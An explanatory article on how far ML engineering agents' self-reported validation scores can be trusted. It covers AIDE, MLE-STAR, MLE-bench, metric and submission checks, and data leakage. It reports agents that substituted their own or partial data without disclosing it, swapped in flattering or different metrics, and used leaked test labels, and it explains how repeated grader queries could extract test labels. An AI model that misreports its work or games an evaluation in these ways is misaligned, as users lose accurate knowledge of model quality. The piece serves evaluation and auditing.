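# Can an AI agent's self-reported validation score be trusted?

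## How an agent produces and reports its own score

A machine-learning engineering agent is software that uses a large language model to do a data scientist's work without a person writing the code. Someone gives it a dataset and a description of what to predict. The agent writes a program, runs it, reads the output, changes the program and runs it again, sometimes for a whole day. It finally delivers a trained model or a table of predictions, usually with a score such as "accuracy 0.87".

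The self-reported score is the performance figure that the agent's own code computes and the agent reports as its result. In benchmarks and competitions, a separate program called the grader later computes a second figure, the graded score, by comparing the agent's predictions with correct answers that the agent never had. In ordinary use there is often no grader, so whoever must decide whether to rely on the model has little information besides the self-reported score.

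### The data, the metric and the file

Many of the tasks researchers use to test these agents come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) includes one about bicycle rental in its tests. The organisers supply two years of hourly records with the weather, the temperature, the wind and whether the day was a holiday. For the first 19 days of each month, the file also gives the number of bikes rented each hour. These known answers are called labels. From the 20th onward the number is missing, and the contestant has to predict it.

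A model can more or less memorise the labelled rows it learns from, so its score on those rows is weak evidence of how it will do on others. Practitioners therefore divide the data into three sets. They fit models on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and use the test set for a final measurement that influenced neither the fitting nor the comparing. Once someone has used a score on test rows to choose between two models, those rows are validation data, whatever the file is called.

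When labelled data are scarce, a single validation set may be too small to give a stable score. Cross-validation uses every row for both training and scoring. The program splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five times, each time scoring the model on a different part left out of training. The cross-validation score is the average of the five results. This takes five times as much computing, and the average is still a validation score if the agent uses it to choose a model.

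The metric is the formula that turns predictions and labels into a score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of right answers. Others are log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The bicycle contest uses the root mean squared logarithmic error, √[(1/n) Σ (log(pᵢ + 1) − log(aᵢ + 1))²], where pᵢ is the predicted count for hour i, aᵢ the actual count and n the number of hours. Because of the logarithms, predicting 200 rentals when there were 100 adds about as much to the error as predicting 20 when there were 10. An agent also has to get right whether a higher score is better, as with accuracy, or a lower one, as in this contest.

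The last piece is the submission file, the table of predictions that goes to the grader. For the bicycle contest, it has one row for every hour in the test set and two columns, the hour and the predicted count. Jiang and colleagues uploaded their agent's file to Kaggle, where it placed 262nd among 3,243 teams. Kaggle contests all share the same structure, which is a large part of why they appeal to people who build agents. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) lists the common interface as a task description, datasets, a metric, a computing environment and a submission format.

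### One run, step by step

The agent that Jiang and colleagues built, AIDE, treats the whole job as a search through possible programs. In their notation S is the set of all possible solutions, each one a Python script, and h is a function that gives every script s a score, for example its validation accuracy. The goal is to find

s* = arg max h(s), over all s in S,

that is, the script with the highest score. Each script the agent tries is a candidate. AIDE stores the candidates in a tree, in which every branch is an attempt to improve on the script above it.

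AIDE starts a run by sending a language model the task description and a short preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names. It asks for a brief plan and a single Python file that carries it out. The instructions require the script to print its score on a held-out validation set and save predictions for the test rows in a submission file. AIDE then runs the script, which loads the labelled data, sets some of it aside, trains a model on the rest, predicts the rows it set aside, compares those predictions with the labels and prints the score.

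The agent must then extract that number from the output, which may contain hundreds of lines of training messages. AIDE does this with another language-model call. The model receives the code and the printed output and fills in a short form: whether there was a bug, a summary of the findings, the value of the metric, and whether lower is better. If the script crashed or the form has no metric value, AIDE marks the candidate as buggy and gives it the worst possible score. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested AIDE with several language models writing the code, but always used GPT-4o to read the output.

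*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent from Google Cloud and KAIST that relies on a fixed phrase instead. The agent's prompts require every script to print "Final Validation Performance:" followed by the score, so that the surrounding program can find it. One printed example is 0.8195542774982028, which is exactly 1,140 right answers out of 1,391. With so few rows, the standard error is about one percentage point, so only the first two of the sixteen decimal digits are meaningful.

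AIDE uses the score to decide what to do next, following a simple hard-coded rule. It first drafts several independent solutions. After that, it may try to repair a failed candidate, up to a limit. Otherwise, it takes the best working candidate so far and asks the language model for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser. The new script runs, prints its own score and is added to the tree. At the end, AIDE returns the candidate with the highest h. MLE-STAR works on one block of code at a time and replaces its current best whenever a new version ties or beats its score.

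These loops run for a long time. Chan and colleagues let AIDE run for 24 hours or until it had produced 500 candidates. MLE-STAR's default settings allow up to 51 scored scripts in a run. Each of two parallel solutions gets four starting models, up to three mergers and sixteen refinements, and the agent then makes five attempts to combine the two solutions. This count excludes the trial scripts that test which part of the code matters most.

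The predictions in the submission file do not always come from the model that was scored. An AIDE script trains, scores and writes its predictions in a single run. In MLE-STAR, a separate final step adapts the winning script to load the test rows. The prompt for that step includes a note that the script no longer needs a validation set and can train on all the labelled data. Training on more data usually makes a better model, but the printed score then comes from an earlier model trained on less data, and the final model has not been scored.

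### The script measures itself

In the formula s* = arg max h(s), each candidate script s computes its own score h(s), using its own scoring procedure rather than one fixed for all candidates. Nam and colleagues write that h(s) "encapsulates the entire process done in s": splitting the data into training and validation sets, training the model, and calculating the metric on the validation rows.

So an edit to the script can raise h either by improving the model or by changing the measurement, for example with a new split that has easier validation rows or a line that discards awkward cases before scoring. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a bug that raises the score as readily as a good idea. It may even select bugs more often, since a bug can produce a jump that real improvements to the model rarely match.

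The agent also has some freedom to choose the metric. MLE-STAR's prompt for the first scripts includes the instruction to "propose an evaluation metric that is reasonable for this task", and AIDE's has the same line. Both agents receive the task description, which names the official metric. A competent model will mostly use that metric, but the prompt leaves it free to print a different one. AIDE's prompt for new drafts includes an instruction to keep the evaluation the same as before, but the program doesn't enforce it.

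The user can instead supply the evaluation separately, as in the optimisation tool now sold by Weco, the company behind AIDE. In the example in Weco's *Writing Eval Scripts*, one file holds the model that the agent may rewrite, and a second file loads the data, imports the model and prints the accuracy. This scores every candidate the same way. The example names its data X_test and y_test, but the accuracy is still a validation score because the agent consults it after every change.

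Other agents search differently but have the same basic problem. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* describes such systems as search policies over a space of candidates, and compares greedy search with tree search and evolutionary methods. All of them need a score to guide the search. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, states the problem most clearly by distinguishing the final usefulness of a piece of work, U, from the validation signal the agent can observe while working, V. Since U is often unavailable during the run, the agent picks the state with the highest V, which may not have a high U.

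Chan and colleagues found that an agent's own score can rise while its score on hidden labels falls. They gave AIDE with GPT-4o 100 hours for each competition, saved the attempt the agent rated best every hour, and graded each saved attempt with the hidden labels. The number of medals generally grew with time, but it occasionally fell because AIDE had replaced a good candidate with a worse one that looked better by its own measure.

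### From the printed figure to performance on new data

A self-reported score can be inaccurate for several unrelated reasons. Five numbers, labeled A to E here, are enough to tell these reasons apart, assuming a score where higher is better.

- A is the figure the agent's code printed.
- B is the required metric, correctly computed on the same validation predictions.
- C is the score of the same candidate after someone has removed any data leakage, meaning the use of information that would be unavailable when the model makes real predictions.
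- D is the score the chosen candidate would get on average on fresh data from the same source.
- E is the graded score, from one particular test set.

The total error of the self-reported score, measured against the grader, is A − E. It splits up like this:

A − E = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D) + (D − E)

The sum is exact and requires no statistical assumptions, because B, C and D each appear once with a plus and once with a minus and cancel out.

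The first difference, A − B, reflects mistakes in the metric or in reading it off the screen. B − C is the effect of leakage, which is easy to introduce in the bicycle contest. If a script picks its validation hours at random, the model can learn from the rentals at three and five o'clock before predicting four o'clock. The real test rows run from the 20th to the end of the month, so the model can't learn from the hours immediately before and after each one it predicts.

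C − D is mostly selection bias, the upward error that comes from reporting the best of many noisy measurements. The winner scored highest partly through luck on the validation rows, which does not carry over to other data. If the agent retrains the winner on more data before predicting, C − D also includes the effect of retraining, which usually has the opposite sign. D − E comes from chance in the particular test set, plus any effect of a malformed submission file or a faulty grader.

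In an invented example, a company wants to predict which customers will leave. The required metric is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on customers who stayed and its accuracy on those who left. The validation set has 800 customers who stayed and 200 who left, and the model is right about 776 of the first group and 136 of the second. The script prints plain accuracy, which is 912 / 1,000 = 0.912. Balanced accuracy is (0.97 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.825.

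| Figure (all numbers invented) | Score | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| A. Printed by the agent's code | 0.912 | |
| B. Required metric, same predictions | 0.825 | 0.087 |
| C. Leakage removed | 0.785 | 0.040 |
| D. Expected on fresh data | 0.770 | 0.015 |
| E. Graded score | 0.776 | −0.006 |

The drops add up to 0.136, which is 0.912 − 0.776. The last drop is negative because this test set happened to be slightly easy for the model.

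Errors that lower the self-reported score can hide errors that raise it. For example, an agent could print a metric that understates its model's performance and also inflate the score through data leakage, and the two errors could nearly cancel. A small gap between the self-reported and graded scores therefore means the total error is small, but it is weaker evidence that each step is sound. The share of the gap attributed to each error also depends on which is corrected first. Removing the leakage before correcting the metric would give the same total, but probably a different split.

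The five figures differ in how hard they are to get. A takes no extra work. B takes a few minutes if the agent saved its validation predictions and the matching labels. To get C, someone has to find the leak, fix the script and run it again. D is what a user of the model wants to know, but nobody observes it directly. E is an estimate of D, usually the best one available, and it requires labels the agent could not access.

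Nam and colleagues give a real case of how wide the total can get. On a Kaggle task called Spaceship Titanic, a revision by their agent raised validation accuracy from 0.8188 to 0.8677. Test accuracy fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343. The gap between the two had been about a point and a half, and after the revision it was more than thirteen. The new script had built some of its input features out of the very column it was supposed to predict. By the only number available to the search, the revision was an improvement of almost five points. (This was with the agent's automatic leakage checker switched off.)

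### MLE-bench

Much of the evidence on self-reported scores comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark that Chan and colleagues at OpenAI published in October 2024. They started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, left out the less carefully vetted community contests, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The tasks include image classification and work with text, audio and tables. The team estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each of 22 tasks in under two hours, not counting training time. Those 22 make up MLE-bench Lite, a cheaper version of the benchmark.

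Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a contest ends. When it did, Chan and colleagues built the MLE-bench version of the contest by making a new split of the public training data, typically holding back 10 percent as the new test set. They checked that the sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. They also wrote a grading script for each competition that applies the official metric locally. An agent gets the labelled training data and the unlabelled test data, and must save a submission file in a set location. It can use a validation server any number of times to check that the file is well formed, but the server never returns a score. Human contestants on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard, while an agent on MLE-bench has only the validation score it computes itself.

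The grader scores the predictions file the agent submits and ignores the score the agent reported. But the agent has already used that score to choose which candidate's predictions to submit.

The benchmark makes results comparable across metrics by converting each graded score into a medal, based on where it would place on the competition's human leaderboard. In a contest with 1,000 teams or more, bronze requires a place in the top 10 percent and silver a place in the top 5 percent. In a contest with fewer than 100 teams, the top 40 percent is enough for bronze. The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal, which is a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) found that plain AIDE won gold twice as often as a variant called Fusion (11.8 against 5.9 percent), although Fusion produced valid files more often and ranked on average 10.4 percentile points higher against human teams. The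 paper therefore bases its conclusions on the percentile.

In the original paper, the best combination, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model, won a medal in 16.9 percent of competitions. The highest figure on the leaderboard in the benchmark's repository is 77.8 percent, from a February 2026 entry called Disarray, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The maintainers marked this entry for known leakage, as they do when an agent's developers acknowledge that it used leaked test labels. The best unmarked entries up to that month, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both scored 61.3 percent. In August 2026, ScienceFlow reported 70.2 percent on all 75 competitions and described this as 4.9 points above the strongest earlier result, a comparison that evidently excludes Disarray. On the 22 Lite competitions, *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports 77.3 percent for its own agent and cites 80.3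 percent for Famou-Agent 2.0 from the public leaderboard as of June.

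## Checking the metric and the submission file

The easiest way to check a self-reported score is to recompute it. This measures A − B from the breakdown above, the difference between the score the agent's code printed (A) and the required metric on the same validation predictions (B). Anyone who has the predictions can do this in a few minutes, without training a model or reading much code.

### Recomputing the score

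The check needs a table with each validation row's identifier, true label and raw model output before any rounding. The labels should come from the original data file, because the agent's script may have dropped or recoded some in its own copy. The user joins the labels to the outputs by identifier, counts the rows, computes the official metric with a standard library function and compares the result with the printed score. The two scores should agree to many decimal places. A difference in the third decimal is too large to come from floating-point rounding and usually means that the rows or the formula differ.

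If the agent didn't save its validation predictions, someone has to add a line to the script and run it again, which can take hours. It is much easier to ask for the predictions file in the task description.

A script can summarize cross-validation by averaging the scores of the five parts or by pooling all the predictions and computing one score. Both methods give the same accuracy when the parts are equal in size, but the results can differ for other metrics. If the root mean squared error is 1 on one half of the data and 3 on the other, the average is 2 but the pooled figure is √((1² + 3²)/2) ≈ 2.24. Either method is reasonable, but a search can't fairly compare one candidate's average with another's pooled score.

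Some evidence suggests that consistent scoring helps. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared the submission with the best self-reported validation score to the one that did best on the hidden test. The first ranked 1.9 percentile points below the second when an agent worked in a single long session and reused one validation pipeline, and 6.8 points below when the agent started from scratch for every attempt. They suggest that reusing the pipeline narrowed the gap, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

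A recomputed score that matches the reported one is not evidence against leakage. The Spaceship Titanic script that built its inputs from the answer column would presumably have passed this check, since 0.8677 can be the correct accuracy of predictions made from leaked answers.

### One set of predictions, several scores

A useless model can look excellent under the wrong metric. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent (positive), and a model predicts "negative" every time. It is right on 950 rows, so its accuracy is 95 percent. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 100 percent on the negatives and 0 percent on the positives, which is 50 percent, the same as random guessing. Another common metric for rare positives is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positives the model found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positives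 it missed. This model's F1 is 0 / (0 + 0 + 50) = 0.

A second model that finds 30 of the 50 positives and raises 40 false alarms is clearly more useful, but its accuracy is lower.

| Metric (invented example) | Always "negative" | Finds 30 of 50, with 40 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| F1, positive class | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| F1, macro average | 0.49 | 0.73 |
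| F1, weighted average | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| F1, micro average | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last four lines are all F1 scores. The macro average weights each class's F1 equally, the weighted average weights it by the class's number of rows, and the micro average pools the counts across classes, which in a case like this gives accuracy. An agent can therefore use the metric named in the task description and print 0.93 for a model that finds no positives. The check has to include the averaging option as well as the metric's name.

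Recomputing the score with the right metric corrects the report but doesn't change which model the agent selected. If the agent used accuracy to choose between these two models, it discarded the second and kept one with an F1 of zero. When the recomputed score differs much from the printed one, the other saved candidates are worth rescoring too.

The metric's direction also needs checking. If the language model that reads AIDE's output treats a higher log loss as better, the search keeps the worst candidates even though every printed score is accurate. This mistake is easier to make with scikit-learn, the standard Python library for this kind of work, because its cross-validation tools negate errors so that higher is always better, and a log loss of 0.40 appears as −0.40. Ranking a few candidates by the recomputed metric quickly shows whether the agent submitted one of the best or one of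 the worst. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a good hint that the script has the two classes reversed, because reversing the ranking turns 0.20 into 0.80.

Metrics such as accuracy and F1 also need a decision threshold, the probability above which the script counts a row as positive. Many scripts try a range of thresholds on the validation rows and print the best result. If a model outputs random numbers and the validation set has 50 positives and 50 negatives, any threshold fixed in advance gives 50 percent accuracy on average. If the script tries every possible threshold and keeps the best, the average rises to 55.8 percent. With 5,000 rows of each class, it rises to only 50.6 percent, so this matters mostly when data are scarce or positives are rare. Recomputing the metric with the agent's threshold gives the same inflated figure, so the user has to check how the script chose the threshold.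 If it used the scored rows, the user has to choose the threshold again on one half of them and measure on the other.

### The right formula on the wrong rows

A script can apply the correct formula to something other than the full validation set. An agent may load only the first 1,000 rows to test its code and never remove the limit, or it may discard rows with missing values before scoring, which may well be the harder ones. Counting the scored rows catches both errors if the user knows how many there should be. It won't catch a script that generates its own data with the right number of rows, so the labels should come from the original file.

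The agent may also report a different number from the validation score the script printed. A training script's output often contains the loss on the training rows, a score for each part of the cross-validation and a score after every pass through the data, and whatever reads the output can pick the wrong line. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper about an agent of the same name, lists brittle reading of the output as one source of missing or wrong scores. A reader can check for this in a minute by searching the run log for the reported number and reading the line it appears on.

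### A bug that gave every model a perfect score

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also describe a real bug in which the agent's scoring code stopped measuring anything. The task came from a Kaggle contest based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. For each comparison, the model predicts whether the first chatbot wins, the second wins, or they tie. The metric is log loss, where 0 is the best possible score.

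In the data, each of the three outcomes has its own column, with a 1 in the column of the outcome that occurred. The agent's script combined these columns into a single label by taking the name of the column containing the 1. A comment in the code described the labels as 0, 1 or 2, but they were text, such as "winner_model_b". The script passed them to scikit-learn's log-loss function with the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels, so none of them matched. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, the function returned 0.0 without an error message, whatever the predictions were.

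In a demonstration with three rows, each with predicted probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the function returns 0.0. The outcome that occurred was assigned a probability of 0.3 in every row, so the true log loss is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20. That is worse than the 1.10 a model would get by giving each outcome one third.

Log loss cannot go below zero, so no later candidate in the search can beat the broken script. It stays the "best" candidate for the rest of the run, even though its underlying model was unremarkable.

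Recomputing the metric from the saved predictions would have exposed this at once. Running the agent's scoring code on deliberately uninformative predictions would also have exposed it, without needing the saved ones. The correct scores for such predictions are easy to work out beforehand. If every row gets the same prediction, AUROC should be 0.5, accuracy should be the share of rows in the predicted class, and log loss should be 0.69 for two classes at 0.5 each or 1.10 for three classes at one third each. Any other result means the scoring code is faulty, and this code would have printed 0.0.

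### Experiments on two research agents

That bug was an accident, but agents might also choose metrics and data in their own favour. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for this in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that design machine-learning experiments, run them and write a paper about the results.

Any public dataset might have been in the language models' training data, so the team invented a task. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each row "accept" or "reject". The rule is a set of conditions that must all hold, such as exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The team tested for four failures: choosing easy datasets, peeking at the test labels, reporting whichever metric is more flattering, and choosing results after seeing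 test scores.

To test how the systems chose datasets, the team made 20 versions of the task, from very easy to very hard, gave them meaningless names, shuffled their order for every run and asked each system to pick four. The prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored these scores and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy data. When the prompt included the previous scores, 47.1 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18.0 percent when the prompt left them out.

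To test for peeking, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly is marked wrong on every flipped label, so it can't score much above 80 or 70 percent without using the test labels. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had peeked. The team found no peeking in 20 runs of each system.

Some scores did exceed the ceiling, for another reason. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent accuracy in three runs and 97.48 percent in a fourth. In these runs, and in another that reported 80.30 percent, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset, although the prompt contained a script for loading the full one. Its papers did not always mention this. One Agent Laboratory run reported 71 percent where the ceiling was 70, and its code used only a subset of the data. An excess of one point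 is not unusual on a small sample, since the standard error with 1,000 rows is about 1.4 points.

The most difficult case is another Agent Laboratory run, which also generated its own data and reported 66 percent, an ordinary-looking score below the ceiling. The reason given in the logs was faster training or prototyping, and the final paper didn't disclose the substitution. Checking the size of the score would not have exposed it, but recomputing the score with labels from the original file would have failed at the first step because the rows would not have matched.

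For the third experiment, the team needed two metrics with equal claims to be the right one. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it:

SWA = Σ Cₛ(Sᵢ) · 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ] / Σ Cₛ(Sᵢ),

where Cₛ(Sᵢ) is the number of shapes in row i, yᵢ is the true label, ŷᵢ the prediction, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Colour-weighted accuracy, CWA, does the same with colours. The team then flipped 30 percent of the test labels among the rows with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more, or among the rows with all four colours, which lowers CWA more. With a simple baseline model, the colour version of the noise gave an SWA of 66.6 percent and a CWA of 61.6 percent. A system that wanted to look good would report the first and forget the second.

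Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric the prompt listed first. When SWA came first, it reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten where SWA was lower than CWA. When CWA came first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, all from the condition where SWA was higher, it reported only SWA. Those three runs are weak evidence of opportunism, because they are very few and the ten runs where it reported only the lower metric point the other way. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both metrics, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and gave F1, the training loss or a measure it had devised instead. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. For the user of a score, an arbitrary substitution is nearly as bad as a self-serving one, though its errors should go in both directions.

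The fourth experiment concerned the internal reward, the step in which a language model judges the finished attempts and picks one to develop or report. In both systems, the model can see test results at this step. The team collected 20 projects with five attempts each, ranked from best to worst on every measure, then made a second version with only the test scores reversed. A system that chose by training and validation results would pick the same attempts in both versions.

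| How often the system chose... | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

So in both systems the test score influences which attempt is kept, and in The AI Scientist v2 it seems to outweigh the other factors. A "test accuracy" in a paper from either system is therefore a validation score in the sense used here, and it has the upward bias that comes from picking the best of many results.

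These were two systems from 2025, working on an artificial task, with only ten runs for each condition of the metric experiment. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to agents built on current models. The faults themselves are cheap to look for, at least for someone with the code and the logs. (Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect them automatically.)

### What to check in the submission file

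A correct score for a good model is no use if the predictions reach the grader in the wrong form. The submission file should be checked against the list of test rows and the sample submission that most contests provide.

The first check is that the file contains every test identifier exactly once, and no others. Identifiers can change by accident. For example, a program that reads "00123" as a number writes it back as 123, and the grader can no longer match the row. The next check is the row count and order. Some graders match predictions to labels by identifier and others by position, so it is safest to keep the order of the sample file. Missing rows often have the same cause as missing validation rows, a cleaning step that drops incomplete records. Test rows must never be dropped, because the grader needs a prediction for each one.

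The column names should match the sample exactly. A common error is an extra unnamed first column of row numbers, which the Python library pandas writes by default. No value should be blank or infinite, and the values should be the kind the metric requires. Log loss and AUROC need probabilities or scores, while accuracy and F1 usually need hard labels (definite choices such as 0 or 1).

On MLE-bench, agents can run this kind of check with the validation server, which returns an error message describing any problem. The benchmark's instructions also require the submission to be a CSV file, even if the original contest asked for another format.

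### Files that pass every check and are still wrong

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) defines the valid submission rate as the share of tasks where the agent produces a file that the evaluation environment can parse and score without runtime or schema errors. A file can be valid in this sense even if its predictions are nonsense.

Shuffled rows are the clearest case of a submission file that looks valid but is wrong. A script might sort the test rows by date before predicting, then paste the predictions next to identifiers that are still in the original order. Every identifier appears once, the columns are right and the values are plausible, but the predictions are matched to the wrong rows. AUROC falls to about 0.5, while accuracy can stay high. If 5 percent of the rows are positive and a perfect model's predictions end up in random order, the expected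 accuracy is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent.

To check whether the submission file matches predictions to the wrong rows, the user can send the validation rows through the same code that writes the file, then join the output to the known labels and score it. If the file scores much worse than the predictions did inside the script, the code that writes the file is at fault. If the script has no reusable step for writing the file, the user can run the model on a few test rows one at a time and compare the answers with the file. Comparing the overall distribution of the predictions with that of the training labels won't reveal the error, because shuffling doesn't change the distribution.

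Submitting hard labels when the metric is log loss is another silent failure. The loss for each row is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. A hard label gives one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0, so a wrong label would have infinite loss. Graders therefore clip the probabilities, for example at 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the loss for a wrong answer −ln(10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 34.5. The loss for a right answer is practically zero.

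If 5 percent of the hard labels are wrong, the average log loss is 0.05 × 34.5 ≈ 1.73, while a file with 0.5 in every row scores 0.69. A model that is right 95 percent of the time therefore scores much worse than one that has learned nothing, only because the script wrote hard labels instead of probabilities. Hard labels would have to be right about 98 percent of the time to beat the constant 0.5. If the same model had given each of its choices a probability of 0.95, its log loss would have been about 0.20. The penalty depends on the clipping. At 10⁻⁷, the hard labels would have a log loss of about 0.81, which is still worse than 0.5 everywhere.

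Hard labels also lower AUROC, though less severely. Rows with the same predicted label are tied, so AUROC reduces to balanced accuracy. For the second model in the table above, that would be 0.78, however well its raw probabilities ranked the rows.

The script can make two more errors of this kind. In a contest with several classes, it may write the probability columns in the model's internal order rather than the order of the sample file. Every row still adds up to 1, so checking the sums doesn't reveal the error. A model that predicts quantities often learns their logarithm, which the script has to convert back. In the bicycle contest, an agent that forgot this step would submit 5.3 for an hour with 200 rentals. The file would be valid, but the error for that hour would be about 3.5 on the contest's logarithmic scale. This error does show up in the distribution of predictions, since none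 would be above 10.

### How often agents produce a valid file

In the first years of MLE-bench, many runs failed before the model could be evaluated. Nam and colleagues give the following rates for the 22 Lite competitions. Their figures for non-Google models come from the benchmark's own records. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose agents, not built for Kaggle contests.

| Agent and language model | Made a submission | Made a valid one |
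|---|---|---|
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 99.7% | 90.3% |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.9% | 78.8% |
| AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 82.1% | 65.7% |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 405B | 72.7% | 51.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 81.8% | 71.2% |
| MLAB, GPT-4o | 84.8% | 63.6% |

With AIDE and GPT-4o, one submitted file in five was invalid. Across all 75 competitions, Chan and colleagues report that this pair made a submission in 70.7 percent of runs and a valid one in 54.9 percent. A server for checking submission files was available throughout, but the transcripts showed that agents didn't always use it, even though the prompt encouraged them to.

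Much of this depended on how the agents were built. Chan and colleagues had already changed AIDE to treat a script without a submission file as buggy and to consider the file when choosing the final candidate. In MLE-STAR, a separate agent writes the file at the end. When both ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, about a tenth of AIDE's submissions were invalid, compared with none of MLE-STAR's.

More recent systems rarely submit invalid files. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports an average valid submission rate of 95.6 percent for its agent, ML-Master 2.0, and describes this as on par with other leading systems. A high rate is weak evidence of careful code, however, because it covers only the final file of each run. An agent can write many failed scripts and still submit a working file, and those failures take little time because, as *MLE-World* points out, a failing program usually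 crashes within seconds.

### Why the format checker gives no score

The MLE-bench server runs each file through the real grader, so it could easily return the score too. If it did, the agent could submit every candidate and keep the one that scored best, which would turn the test set into a second validation set. The graded score would then have the same upward error as the self-reported one, and comparing the two would reveal much less.

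An agent with unlimited use of the server could even recover the labels. Suppose the server returned accuracy on 1,000 test rows, each with two possible answers. The agent submits any file, then changes the prediction in one row and submits again. Accuracy rises by 0.001 if the new answer is right and falls by 0.001 if the old one was. Repeating this for every row takes 1,001 submissions in total and gives the agent every label, and so a perfect file, without a model.

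Kaggle handles the same problem by limiting submissions and splitting the test set. A public leaderboard shows contestants their scores on one part, and a private leaderboard uses the other part for the final ranking. Chan and colleagues found that human submissions still sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, so they compare agents against the private one. If people can overfit with about five submissions a day, an agent with unlimited tries could overfit much more.

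By contrast, NatureBench, in which agents try to match published results from the Nature family of journals, gives them an evaluation service that returns a score as often as they like. Following the benchmark's protocol, Brilliantov and colleagues count a task as a success if the best score from anywhere in the run beats the published result by a set margin. This is a fair way to compare agents that all have the same access, but the best score is likely to overestimate how well the model that produced it would do on new data.

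## How data leakage inflates a validation score

Data leakage (B − C in the breakdown above) can make a score much too high even if the score passes all of these checks.

The problem is much older than AI agents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that each found leakage in scientific papers using machine learning, for a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers from 30 fields. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that even this is a vast underestimate, because reviewers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample. One review on the list found problems in 156 of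 171 legal studies. However, the list only includes reviews that found errors, so it can't show how common they are overall.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this record with prediction contests, where an impartial organiser withholds the test answers from contestants. A scientist usually has the whole dataset while building the model and must take care to keep the training and test data separate. An agent computing its own validation score is in the same position as the scientist, even when its task comes from a contest.

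### Which leaks a hidden test set reveals

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Sorting leaks by the step that introduces them is more practical for someone reading an agent's script.

| Step in the script | Leak | Validation score | Hidden test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading columns | Variable recorded after the moment of prediction | Too high | Too high if the test file has the column |
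| Building features | Feature computed from the target | Too high | Accurate, and often low |
| Building features | Features selected using all the labels | Too high | Accurate |
| Building features | Scaling or filling gaps using all the rows | Usually barely changed | Usually barely changed |
| Splitting | Same person or record on both sides | Too high | Too high if the test rows also overlap with the training rows |
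| Splitting | Future rows used to predict past ones | Too high | Too high if the test rows come from the same period |
| Training | Validation rows in the training data | Too high | Accurate |

A hidden test set reveals a leak only when the leaked information is missing from the test rows, because the leak then raises the validation score but not the graded score. If the test rows contain the same information, both scores are too high, and their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate.

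### Variables recorded too late

```python
patients = pd.read_csv("patients.csv")
y = patients["hypertension"]
X = patients.drop(columns=["hypertension"])   # still has "takes_bp_drugs"
```

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study whose model for predicting high blood pressure included the use of blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. Doctors prescribe these drugs after the diagnosis, so a model meant to find undiagnosed patients would not have this information.

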